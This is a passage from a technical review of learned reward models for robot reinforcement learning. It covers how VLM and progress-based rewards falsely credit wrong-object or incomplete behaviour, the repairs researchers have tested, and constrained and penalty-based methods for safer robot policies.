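Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, with a VLM's judgement of whether the task was complete as the only reward. In five training runs the reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut, so the policy could earn the full reward without assembling anything.

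The researchers measured this kind of error on a different task, in which a robot moves a can. From each of three successful demonstrations, they made clips ending at every time step. The VLM classified 26.1% of the unfinished clips as successes. It also classified every finished clip correctly, so a test on complete demonstrations alone would have found no errors.

RoboReward's false positives caused similar trouble on a real robot. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve π0, a general-purpose robot policy, and tested the results in 20 trials per task:

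| Reward | One-stage task | Two-stage task |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20% | 20% |
| RoboReward 4B | 55% | 20% |
| Robometer | 85% | 70% |

Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave its highest score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. The training system treated that score as task completion, so it ended the rollout early and reinforced the mistake. With Robometer, the policy learned to avoid some of its original errors, including collisions and moving the wrong object. They do not say how often these errors occurred before and after training. Still, the result suggests that training on progress can reduce collisions, perhaps because collisions get in the way of finishing the task.

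The drawer experiments show that Robometer can also reward manipulating the wrong object. Its published training recipe subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress (a value from 0 to 1), and ends the rollout when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In rollouts from the restricted drawer experiment, the predicted probability reached this threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It did so at step 236 on average in wrong-object failures and step 295 in successes, out of 300 steps. Because each extra step loses a point, the recipe also favoured the wrong-drawer rollouts for ending sooner.

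Robometer seems less reliable when the objects are similar. In the stacking task, its average score for wrong stacks was 0.52 to 0.67 with the near-red decoy and 0.12 to 0.17 with the blue one. An engineer should therefore test a reward model with the objects the robot will have to tell apart.

### When errors in a surrogate do harm

A surrogate reward is hackable if raising it can lower the true reward. Leaving part of the task out of a surrogate does not always make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, a surrogate that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A surrogate that counts only the attic is hackable, because the two omitted rooms are together worth more than the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen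 to cleaning only the attic raises the surrogate from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the problem persists even among policies that already score close to the maximum on the surrogate.

Whether Robometer training did harm on the drawer task depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure is worth −c, and other failures are worth 0. Training with Robometer changed the average value of a rollout by 0.102 − 0.109c, so it made the policy worse if c is above about 0.94. It helped if opening the wrong drawer is only a nuisance, but it may have done more harm than good if that drawer holds something fragile or dangerous. Training on the true opening changed the average by 0.139 − 0.016c, which is better than the Robometer result for any c of zero or more.

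Luo and colleagues cite work by Fluri and colleagues (2025) showing that a learned reward can have a low prediction error and still produce a policy with high regret, meaning that the policy's true return is far below the best possible. This can happen because the error is an average over a particular set of rollouts, and training can lead the policy to behaviour that the set rarely includes.

Shang and colleagues studied which errors matter during training. In the simplest case they analyse, the policy's preference for an output y grows at the rate

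π(y) × (r(y) − r̄)

where π(y) is the probability that the policy currently produces y, r(y) is its reward, and r̄ is the average reward. An output that scores below the average generally becomes less likely, as in the reweighting rule, so a mistake about exactly how bad it is usually does little harm. A wrong score for a very rare output also has little effect, because π(y) is close to 0. Errors are most likely to do harm when they give a common, bad output an above-average score.

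This analysis also shows how an accurate score for partial success can slow learning. Suppose a policy produces the best output 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The preference for the mediocre output grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, more than 17 times as fast as the preference for the best one, which grows at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. If the mediocre output had also received −1, only the preference for the best output would have grown. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time if the best one is rare enough at the start.

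They tested this by training language models to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward only for following both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including some where half a point for each worked and the reward only for following both failed.

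The theory assumes a much simpler policy than a robot's, and the experiments used only language models. The same pattern may still explain why the simulated arm trained by Popov and colleagues kept holding its brick, since grasping was easy and stacking was rare. An engineer can check for this risk by counting how often the starting policy reaches the partial result and how often it finishes the task. If it never finishes, removing the partial credit would leave it with no reward to learn from.

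## Adding bad behaviour to the training data, and other repairs to the score

When a reward model gives high scores for opening the wrong drawer, engineers need to fix the scoring, because gentler training only slows the damage. Some repairs add examples of failure to the reward model's training data or prompt. Others keep the same model but change the questions engineers ask it, the pictures they show it, or the weight they give its score.

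### Why robot datasets hold few failures

Bad examples are easier to collect from language models than from robots, because a company can run many copies of a model in parallel and people can judge the text directly. Tian and colleagues explain that a robot policy produces motor commands, which nobody can judge until a robot has carried them out. Each attempt takes time, someone has to reset the scene, and a bad attempt can break something.

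Many failures never reach a public dataset. Imitation learning copies the behaviour in its training data, so teams filter out failed attempts. Companies that test self-driving cars keep most of their crash recordings private. Tian and colleagues therefore first ask laboratories and companies to stop discarding the failures that already occur in testing, debugging and everyday operation. Staging dangerous failures is a smaller part of their proposal.

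### Making failures out of successes

The easiest negative examples to produce are synthetic. Engineers take a video of a successful demonstration and play part of it backwards, cut it short, or change the instruction so that it no longer matches the video.

Rewinding part of a demonstration video gives a model examples in which its score should fall. To train Robometer, Liang and colleagues pick three moments in a demonstration and make two clips. One runs from the first moment to the third, and the other also reaches the third but then plays backwards to the second, with progress targets that fall during the rewind. But a lift played backwards does not look like a real drop, and *Event2Reward* notes more generally that reversing or repeating frames cannot add a failure state that the demonstration never contained.

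For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues cut successful videos off at early, middle and late points and gave the clips lower grades. This method leaves a similar gap, because the clips show work that is unfinished but tidy.

Changing the instruction takes more effort. In Lee and colleagues' pipeline, a VLM describes the video, a language model proposes other instructions that the video fulfils only partly or not at all, and another VLM check rejects examples whose grade does not fit. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "place pepper in the shelf" gets partial credit because the robot moved the pepper, while "clean the pot on the stove" gets none. Clipping and relabelling together produced 54,135 examples.

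Lee and colleagues tested the value of these examples by training their 4-billion-parameter model without them. The table gives the mean error in grades on RoboRewardBench, where lower is better.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

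They conclude that RoboArena's natural failures are too narrow to train a general model because they come from one type of robot. Another explanation fits the figures equally well. The benchmark's failures outside RoboArena are also clipped videos and changed instructions, so the model did better on the kinds of edits it had trained on. Adding the synthetic failures made no noticeable difference to its performance on natural ones. Natural failures from a different robot would show which explanation is right.

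Training on changed instructions did not prevent the drawer problem either. RoboReward 8B was trained this way, but Luo and colleagues found that it gave wrong-drawer rollouts the same mean score as correct ones, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend adding negative examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. A team could make some of these by changing only the object in the instruction, for example from "middle drawer" to "upper drawer".

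### Comparing failed rollouts with successful ones

Robometer learns from real failures by comparing pairs of rollouts, because it is usually clear which one is better. Its training set, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, including many failed and clumsy attempts.

During training, the network receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each, so it cannot use a video's length as a clue. It outputs a number z, which gives the probability that the first video is better:

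σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is −log σ(z) if the first video is better and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is. With z = 2, the network gives a probability of 0.88 that the first video is better, so the loss is 0.13 if it is and 2.13 if it isn't.

Some pairs contrast a success with a failure, or one rollout with another that got further. Other pairs come from edited or mismatched demonstrations, so the comparison loss doesn't require real failures. Liang and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on videos from places not in the training data. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank failed, flawed and successful rollouts.

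| Training | VOC | Kendall's tau | Mean final score, successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

VOC hardly changed, but the ranking improved a great deal. About two thirds of that improvement came from the comparisons alone, without any failed rollouts. The failures mattered more in a smaller simulated experiment, where adding comparisons to 1,709 demonstrations raised tau from 0.63 to 0.74, and then adding 1,929 failed rollouts raised it to 0.92. When Liang and colleagues used these smaller models to train policies on two new simulated tasks, the policies learned fastest with the model whose training data included failed rollouts.

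A comparison does not show when the worse rollout went wrong. It also provides little information about careful handling, because the paired real rollouts differ in outcome or progress. A rollout that finishes the task gently is not paired with one that finishes it roughly.

### Marking the moment when something is lost

Suppose a robot drops a cup on its way to a shelf and picks it up again. Nobody can say whether progress after the drop is 0.2 or 0.3, but it is clearly lower than just before the drop and lower than after the recovery. *Event2Reward* trains on such local comparisons. For each marked moment during the loss, the penalty is

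ℓ = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the model's score at that moment, p_before and p_after are its scores before the drop and after the recovery, and m is a margin. If the scores before and after are 0.60 and 0.65 and the margin is 0.1, a score of 0.55 during the loss gets a penalty of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a score of 0.50 or less gets none. Similar rules cover stalls, attempts that get no further, and losses from which the robot never recovers. Successful rollouts without such events keep their time labels, which set the scale.

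The labels come from about 100,000 recordings of real robots. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators marked events independently, and a third party reviewed disagreements. On 8,146 RoboArena recordings, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time.

A controlled experiment tested whether this kind of label matters. The researchers continued training one reward model with different labels and used each resulting version to train policies on four long simulated tasks. They measured success averaged over the course of policy training:

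| Labels | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| Time labels only | 19.6% |
| Time labels and comparisons of whole rollouts | 19.4% |
| Time labels and event labels | 36.7% |
| Same data as the version with event labels, with their loss switched off | 19.1% |

The last row shows that the extra recordings did not cause the gain. Comparisons of whole rollouts improved Robometer's rankings but did not help here, because these policies trained on a shaping reward. That reward depends on how the score changes from one moment to the next, and comparing whole rollouts does not specify what those changes should be.

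With event labels alone, the model's scores were all close to zero and varied by only 0.002 within an average rollout, too little to guide a policy. The model trained on both event and time labels kept a useful range of scores, but it ordered them correctly in only 54.5% of the comparisons from held-out rollouts with unrecovered losses, up from 41.6% with time labels alone.

The full system was tested more widely. Over 40 simulated tasks, policies reached an average success of about 63% with *Event2Reward*, 48% with Robometer and 44% with a success-only reward. On a real arm, after 30 minutes of training, the averages were as follows:

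| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| *Event2Reward* | 60.0% | 90.0% |

For each real task, both learned models first adapted to five successful rollouts and five flawed ones. Marking the events in the flawed rollouts took a person about a minute per task, which is little work for the improvement. The large event dataset seems to matter less once a team has such examples. When the researchers skipped the training stage that used it, success on ten simulated tasks fell by only 2 to 3 points, less than the spread between repeated runs.

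In this scheme, an event is a change in the state of the task. A failed grasp counts as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object, and if the robot hits the shelf without losing progress, the collision gets no label.

### Putting failures in the prompt

Failures can also be used without retraining. Tian and colleagues put them in the prompt of GVL, which asks a VLM to score shuffled frames, and measured how well its scores then matched human rankings in RoboArena. They tried three kinds of examples.

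For the first, a language model condensed the evaluators' comments on each task into written descriptions of typical failures, such as grasping the right object but not letting go. These descriptions barely helped. Tian and colleagues suggest that current VLMs struggle to connect a written criterion with what a particular robot's mistake looks like from a particular camera.

Adding video frames of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on pick-and-place and push-and-pull tasks. Failures in these tasks tend to be obvious, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. The frames were not enough for tool use, where faults are subtler.

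When the researchers also supplied a score for each step of the failed rollout, accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's estimate fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included these scores.

Tian and colleagues used GVL to produce the step scores. They had it score each pair of rollouts ten times and kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference. They then used the less-preferred rollout's scores as the example in the prompt. Because human preferences guided this selection, the gain cannot be credited to the failure videos alone.

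The selection also guarantees little about individual steps. If each of the ten attempts independently had a 55% chance of ordering the pair correctly, at least one would match the human's ordering more than 99.9% of the time. A set of scores can pass because its totals are right, even if it penalises the wrong step.

The researchers tested the model on the same tasks the failures came from, so the experiment supports showing a model failures from the task it will be used on, but does not test whether failures from one task help with another. There were few pouring and tool-use tasks, so chance may also explain part of the gain.

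Even so, the result bears on an objection that Tian and colleagues discuss, that VLMs have already seen plenty of accidents on the web. If that exposure were enough, a few more failures in the prompt should not have helped. They answer that web data lack examples of robot mistakes paired with people's judgements of how bad they are.

### Describing the video before judging it

A prompt can also reduce false praise without any examples of failure. In *D&A*, Memmel and colleagues argue that a VLM that knows the intended task tends to see that task being done. They split the judgement into three steps:

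1. The model lists the objects in the scene, using both the video and the instruction. The list includes objects that do not matter for the task.
2. In a separate query, it describes what the robot does, using the list but without seeing the instruction.
3. In another query, it reads the description and the instruction, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each moment against that criterion.

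The list of objects was essential. With Gemini 3.7 Flash and Robometer's test videos, Kendall's tau was 0.486 when the model scored the video directly and 0.561 when it first wrote a success criterion. Adding a separate description without the list lowered tau to 0.457, because descriptions left out important objects or did not identify them clearly. Adding the list as well raised it to 0.626. Stronger models gain less from the procedure, probably because they make fewer such mistakes.

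Memmel and colleagues also trained policies with these scores. In one task, a real robot arm had to put fruit in a bowl but kept grasping a toy ice cream cone, and it succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of reinforcement learning with *D&A*, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which gave high scores to both the fruit and the cone, its success rate ended at 5%.

The final score can reflect only what the description contains, and Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that exact distances and positions are hard to put into words. The description may leave out a light scrape, and even if it mentions one, the success criterion may not count it, because the criterion describes the finished state. The method also needs the complete video before it can score any moment, so it is better suited to training after each rollout than to stopping a robot in the middle of one.

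### Putting the other objects back

In a simulator, engineers can remove the evidence that misleads the reward model. Luo and colleagues do this with a re-rendered reward. After each rollout, their software copies the simulator's record of the scene, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames.

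If the robot has stacked the wrong cube, the new frames show that cube back in its place on the table, so no stack is visible. In the starting policy's rollouts, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.67 with the original frames and 0.01 with the new ones. The mean for correct stacks stayed at 0.55.

The change carried over to training. In the cube arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, training on the re-rendered reward reduced them from 20% to 0%, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, the re-rendered reward did about as well as the true opening of the drawer:

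| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong-object failures, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong-object failures, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 18.3% | 10.8% |
| True opening | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The simulation columns show changes from the starting policy, and the real-arm columns show results after training in simulation.

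Simpler corrections failed. Setting the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved also punished successful rollouts, because the arm often nudged other drawers on its way. Subtracting the score a rollout would earn if the instruction named the wrong drawer still left wrong-object failures ranked above successes. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back still increased wrong-object failures, so the improvement came from the reset itself.

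The method needs a list of the objects that the instruction names and a simulator that provides the position of every object. A policy trained this way can run on a real robot, as the drawer results show, but a team that trains directly on real hardware cannot move objects back inside a camera image.

Re-rendering the scene can also hide unsafe behaviour. If the robot knocks over a vase on its way to the drawer, the software renders the vase upright again before Robometer scores the scene. This keeps the robot from earning reward for moving the wrong object, but any damage to that object would need a separate penalty.

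### Discounting scores when two estimates disagree

An optional rule in Robo-Dopamine gives a new progress estimate less weight when the forward and backward estimates disagree, which tends to happen in unfamiliar scenes. Tan and colleagues calculate

d = |Φ_B − Φ_F| / Φ̄  and  w = exp(−αd²)

where Φ_F and Φ_B are the forward and backward estimates, Φ̄ is their mean, and α sets how strict the rule is. The new progress score is

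Φ_new = Φ_old + (w/2)·(Φ̄ − Φ_old + Δ)

where Δ is the change that the model sees since the previous moment.

Suppose the old score is 0.5, Δ is 0.1, and α is 20, the value in one of the paper's simulated experiments. If the two estimates are 0.72 and 0.68, w is 0.94 and the score rises to 0.64. If they are 0.9 and 0.5, the mean is the same but w is about 0.001, so the score stays at about 0.5 and the robot gains almost nothing from reaching a scene where the two estimates disagree this much.

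The same rule can also prevent a deserved penalty. If the robot drops a cup and the mess is unfamiliar, the two estimates may disagree, and the rule then keeps the score where it was before the drop. The rule also misses errors that both estimates share, which are plausible because both come from the same network. Tan and colleagues' ablation experiments do not test the rule separately.

### Whether uncertainty estimates could replace bad data

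Consistency weighting is a simple form of uncertainty estimate, and some researchers would rather improve such estimates than collect failures. No dataset can cover every way a robot might fail, and gathering failures near people is dangerous. A reward model with good uncertainty estimates could withhold reward in situations its training data didn't cover. Tian and colleagues take this objection seriously and cite work in which uncertainty estimates made reward models for language more reliable.

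They reply that successes alone give almost no basis for estimating false positives, the failures that a model accepts as successes. Suppose an engineer has 200 successful videos and sets a threshold that 95% of them pass. The share of failures that also pass could be 5% or 60%, and the engineer could not find out which by adding more successful videos.

The drawer experiments support this reply. RoboReward 8B's mean score of 0.95 for wrong-drawer rollouts is an average over the model's probabilities for the five grades, and it corresponds to an average grade of 4.8. To score that high, the model must have put at least 80% of its probability on the top grade, on average. Because it was so confident in its wrong grades, an uncertainty estimate based on those probabilities would have flagged few of these rollouts.

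Liang and colleagues made a more direct but limited comparison, using several methods to detect failures in seven real tasks. A baseline that used token uncertainty, a measure of how unsure a model is about its own output, had an average F1 of 0.48, while Robometer reached 0.81. Robometer scored higher on six tasks and tied on towel folding. More sophisticated uncertainty estimates might narrow the gap.

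The reply makes a convincing case that failures are needed, but a team can still use uncertainty estimates alongside them. Checking a threshold takes far fewer failures than training a model. If 10 of 100 labelled failures pass, the true rate for failures of that kind is probably between about 4% and 16%. Uncertainty estimates can also help a team decide which new rollouts to label, and Tian and colleagues themselves suggest that failures that current models score with high uncertainty may be especially useful.

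### Which repairs have trained a policy

A better score on recorded videos does not guarantee a better policy, so it matters how researchers tested each repair. Training policies with and without a repair gives the clearest evidence. Success with a complete system is weaker evidence for any one part of it. The researchers who trained policies measured success, speed or wrong-object failures, but none measured how gently the robot handled things.

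| Repair | What it adds or changes | What it leaves out | Test of the repair itself | Policies trained with the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped videos and changed instructions (RoboReward) | Unfinished work; videos that do not match the instruction | States that occur only in real failures | Recorded videos | Yes, real arm |
| Comparisons with failed rollouts (Robometer) | Which rollout got further | When it went wrong | Policies on two simulated tasks | Yes, real arms |
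| Event labels (*Event2Reward*) | When progress stalls, falls or recovers | Rough handling that costs no progress | Policies on four simulated tasks | Yes, simulation and real arm |
| Failures in the prompt (GVL) | How this task goes wrong | Failures of other tasks | Recorded videos | No |
| Describe, then assess (*D&A*) | A description made without the instruction | Details that are hard to put into words | Recorded videos | Yes, real arms |
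| Re-rendered reward | No credit for moving other objects | Damage to those objects | Policies in simulation, then tried on a real arm | Yes, the same policies |
| Consistency weighting (Robo-Dopamine) | Less weight for doubtful scores | Errors that both estimates share | None | Yes, though the rule is optional |

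## Scoring quality and safety separately

Even a repaired progress score measures only progress, so engineers who also care about spills, collisions or rough contact can measure those separately. In training, they can use these measurements to penalize the policy, to limit the average harm it may cause, or to check that a rollout satisfies a written rule from start to finish.

### What engineers can measure

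A simulator makes many aspects of execution quality easy to compute. Besides collisions, drops and path length, Wang and colleagues record in *RoboEval* how much a two-armed robot's hands differ in height and velocity. They measure smoothness by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. For four positions x₀ to x₃, each a time Δt apart, the jerk is

(x₃ − 3x₂ + 3x₁ − x₀) / Δt³

Positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give a jerk of 0. If the last position is 5, the jerk is 2/Δt³.

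Combining these measurements into a single score requires choosing a common scale and weights, as Genua and colleagues point out. In *RoboEval*, even the safety measures did not favour the same policy on every task. *BOT-Scale* (2026) notes that such benchmarks usually list quality measures beside the main score without using them to calculate it. It computes its own score from records of the robot's behaviour, so the score and its explanation come from the same data.

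### The price of a spill

The simplest way to use a measurement of quality or safety is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty has to go into the base reward, because if a spill lowers only the progress score, correct shaping cancels the effect of that drop on the total reward.

In the cup example with a success reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the careful rollout A earns 0.37 and the hasty rollout B earns 0.68. If a spill at step 20 costs c, B's return becomes

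0.99³⁹ − 0.99¹⁹c ≈ 0.68 − 0.83c

A has the higher return if the penalty c is greater than about 0.37. The penalty has to be this large because B arrives 60 steps sooner, and discounting favours earlier arrival. With γ = 0.999 the threshold drops to about 0.06, and without discounting any penalty gives A the higher return.

If the detector catches only half of all spills, the average penalty per spill is c/2, so the threshold doubles to about 0.74. False alarms raise the threshold further. If the detector catches a share h of spills and flags a share f of careful rollouts, also at step 20, the penalty must exceed 0.37/(h − f). With h = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.93.

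A penalty can also be too large. Suppose careful carrying still leads to a spill at step 20 in 10% of attempts, and the detector is perfect. A robot that never reaches the tray earns 0, as C does.

| Penalty | Careful | Hasty | Standing still | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0 | Hasty |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0 | Hasty |
| 1 | 0.29 | −0.15 | 0 | Careful |
| 5 | −0.04 | −3.46 | 0 | Standing still |

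Careful carrying is best only for penalties between about 0.41 and 4.5. If the careful robot spilled half the time, that range would shrink to 0.74–0.90, and above a spill rate of about 55% no penalty would make careful carrying the best choice. Early in training, a robot that rushes and always spills does better by standing still once the penalty exceeds 0.82, so a penalty of 1, which suits a skilled robot, could stop an unskilled one from practising.

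### A limit instead of a price

Instead of choosing a penalty, an engineer can choose how much harm to tolerate and let training find the price. The problem is then to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the policy's expected return, J_c is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. The usual method turns this into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two steps:

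1. Improve the policy on J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).
2. Update the weight: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)), where η is a small step size.

The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below it.

Suppose each spill has a cost of 1, discounted like the reward, so B has a cost of 0.83 and A has a cost of 0. The cost limit is 0.1, η is 0.1, and λ starts at 0. While the policy is hasty, λ rises by about 0.073 per update. The sixth update raises λ above 0.37, and the policy switches to careful carrying. λ then falls by 0.01 per update, and after seven updates it is below 0.37 and the policy becomes hasty again. Over time, the policy is hasty for about one update in eight, and its average cost matches the limit.

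A neural network changes more gradually than this, but *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) lists such oscillation among the method's known weaknesses. The limit also applies only on average, so a policy that spills in 12% of its rollouts would satisfy it. If every policy that carries the cup breaks the limit, λ keeps rising until standing still is the best policy.

### Constrained training in simulated homes

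Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. A mobile robot with an arm had to find objects, pick them up, or do both in simulated homes. The reward was for success only, and two written rules defined the costs:

- **Object cost:** 1 for a step in which one object moves or turns by more than a set amount, and 2 if several do.
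- **Robot cost:** 1 for a step in which the robot hits something that could damage it.

The comparison methods were FLaRe, which trains on success alone, and a version of FLaRe that subtracts the costs from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. The researchers set the limits at 20% of the costs FLaRe settled at. The table shows the sum of the two costs.

| Training | Find: success, cost | Pick up: success, cost | Find and pick up: success, cost |
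|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 82%, 12.4 | 91%, 7.1 | 61%, 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty | 75%, 4.8 | 92%, 7.5 | 45%, 18.2 |
| Constraint | 87%, 1.9 | 93%, 0.4 | 64%, 8.1 |

The fixed penalty reduced costs on two tasks, but success fell on both. The constraint reduced costs much more without this drop in success. Zhang and colleagues tested only one fixed weight, so these results do not prove that an adjustable weight is always better. They also report two different values for the constrained policy's cost on the pick-up task, 0.4 and 1.2, though both are far below the other costs.

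Stricter limits reduced success modestly. On the finding task, tightening the limit from 50% to 10% of FLaRe's cost lowered the measured cost from 5.9 to 1.2 and success from 87% to 82%.

The improvement was largest in the worst rollouts. The highest cost in any test rollout was 358 with FLaRe and no more than about 10 with the constrained policy. *SafeVLA*'s project page describes an unconstrained robot that completed its task of finding and holding a bowl, but pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm along the way.

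These results come from simulation, where a program can read every object's position and collisions break nothing. Training on predictions can limit unsafe exploration on a physical robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a model to predict video from the robot's actions, then estimates both progress and collision risk from those predictions.

### Rules checked over the whole rollout

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that an average cost does not express, such as "never tilt the cup too far, and reach the tray in the end". Its rules can require a condition to hold always, eventually, until some other event, or within a time window. Each rollout also gets a number called robustness, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks the rule.

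Suppose a rule requires that the cup always tilts less than 20° and eventually comes within 2 cm of its place on the tray. The score for the "always" part is the smallest value of (20 − tilt)/20 over the rollout, and the score for the "eventually" part is the largest value of (2 − distance)/2. Because both parts must hold, the robustness is the smaller of the two scores.

| Rollout | Largest tilt | Smallest distance | Always | Eventually | Robustness |
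|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12° | 0.5 cm | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| B | 30° | 0.5 cm | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| C | 12° | 10 cm | 0.4 | −4 | −4 |

Only A satisfies the rule. B fails because it tilts at one moment, and nothing it does later can change that. But with a reward for the change in score, a later recovery can cancel the drop.

The sign of the robustness depends only on the thresholds, but its size also depends on the scales. If the distance margin were divided by 20 instead of 2, C would score −0.4 and rank above B. The robustness also reflects only the worst moment, so once the cup has tilted to 30°, tilting it to 30° again does not lower the score. Tilt is also an imperfect proxy for spilling, since a very full cup can spill at 12°.

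### Acting before a spill

By the time a cup spills, it may be too late to correct the movement. Tayal and Nambi therefore train a network to predict the worst safety margin that lies ahead. If ℓ(s) is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the value of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of γᵗℓ(sₜ)

A cup moving too fast to stop without spilling has a negative value before any water leaves it.

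During training, ShieldVLA uses the network's safety prediction to choose what to optimize. If the network predicts that the policy's action is safe, training considers only the task reward. Otherwise, training ignores the task reward and changes the action to raise its predicted safety. A Lagrangian method instead balances the task reward against a safety penalty in every state.

In five simulated environments, ShieldVLA's safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher. A rollout counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal without any violations. When fetching objects in homes, ShieldVLA succeeded in 49% of rollouts and SafeVLA in 34%, so both failed in most rollouts.

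Tayal and Nambi tested the gate by replacing it with an ordinary penalty from the same safety network on a navigation task. Success fell from 54% to 33%, and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8. This supports gating, but only in one environment, and they have not yet validated the method on physical robots.

Training alone can't guarantee that a policy stays within a limit. *VLSA* (2025) makes this criticism of SafeVLA and proposes explicit constraints that apply while the robot is running. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that real robots will need physical barriers or filters as well as safer policies.

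### A progress reward that works with force penalties

Progress rewards do not always favour haste. In *APEX*, Wang, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to climb onto platforms up to 0.8 m high, slightly more than the length of its legs. They wanted it to climb with its arms, torso and legs because jumping that high would require violent impacts.

Their ratchet progress reward compares the current state with the best state so far in the attempt:

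- 0 if the robot has set a new best;
- −1 if it has not.

For climbing, the stalling penalty applies separately to the height of the lower body and the forward position of the centre of mass, with a weight of 4 on each. A robot that stalls on both therefore loses 8 per step until it reaches the goal.

A separate penalty covers contact force. For a force F above 500 newtons, it is

exp(0.01 × (F − 500)) − 1

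The penalty is 1.7 for a force of 600 newtons and 147 for 1,000 newtons, which is equivalent to about 18 steps without progress. For the robot's head, which carries a sensor, the penalty starts at zero force and rises ten times as steeply.

The cup example shows why the two rewards work well together. A and B both set a new best at every step until they reach the tray, so both earn 0 from the ratchet reward, with or without discounting. C stands still for 190 steps and loses 1 at each of them. B gains nothing by arriving sooner, so even a tiny spill penalty puts A first, whereas the discounted success reward required a penalty of 0.37.

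With the ratchet reward alone, a robot could also creep forward without ever finishing. *APEX* adds a reward for ending in a suitable posture, which the robot receives only after reaching the goal and only in the last second of the episode. Arriving early does not increase this reward, so the robot is encouraged to finish but not to hurry.

Wang and colleagues compared six other task rewards for climbing up:

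| Task reward | Force penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a forward speed | Full | Stuck at the platform edge |
| Curiosity plus a reward for success | Full | Never found the sequence of movements |
| Closeness to the goal | Full | Could not balance climbing against the penalties |
| Closeness to the goal | One tenth | Reached the goal by jumping, with hard impacts |
| Moving towards the goal | Full | Moved back and forth at the edge |
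| Improvement on the previous step | Full | Moved back and forth at the edge |
| New best progress (ratchet) | Full | Climbed in 98.8% of 1,000 simulated trials |

The closeness reward is a level reward, so the robot earns more by getting near the goal quickly, which works against the force penalties. The last two rewards before the ratchet recreate the circling-bicycle problem. Under the ratchet reward, the robot earns nothing for repeating progress it has already made.

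The ratchet policy had much lower peak forces than the jumping policy, but the jumping policy trained with much weaker force penalties, so this comparison alone does not show that the ratchet reward is gentler. Stronger evidence is that with full penalties, the closeness reward failed and the ratchet reward succeeded. The robot's average peak force in simulation was still 638 newtons, above the threshold where penalties begin. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 44 of 45 climbs. In one recorded climb, the torso paused at the edge while the robot placed its leading leg, even though each step of waiting lowered the reward.

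### Asking people about named qualities

Force and tilt are measurable, but other qualities are easier to recognise than to define. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), people compare two rollouts on each quality they consider relevant, such as speed, carefulness or hygiene. In the cup example, a person could prefer A for care and B for speed without deciding which matters more.

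A reward model learns to score a rollout on any quality that a person names. It is trained to predict which of two rollouts people prefer. The prediction uses σ, as in Robometer's comparisons, but applies it to the difference between the two rollouts' scores on the named quality.

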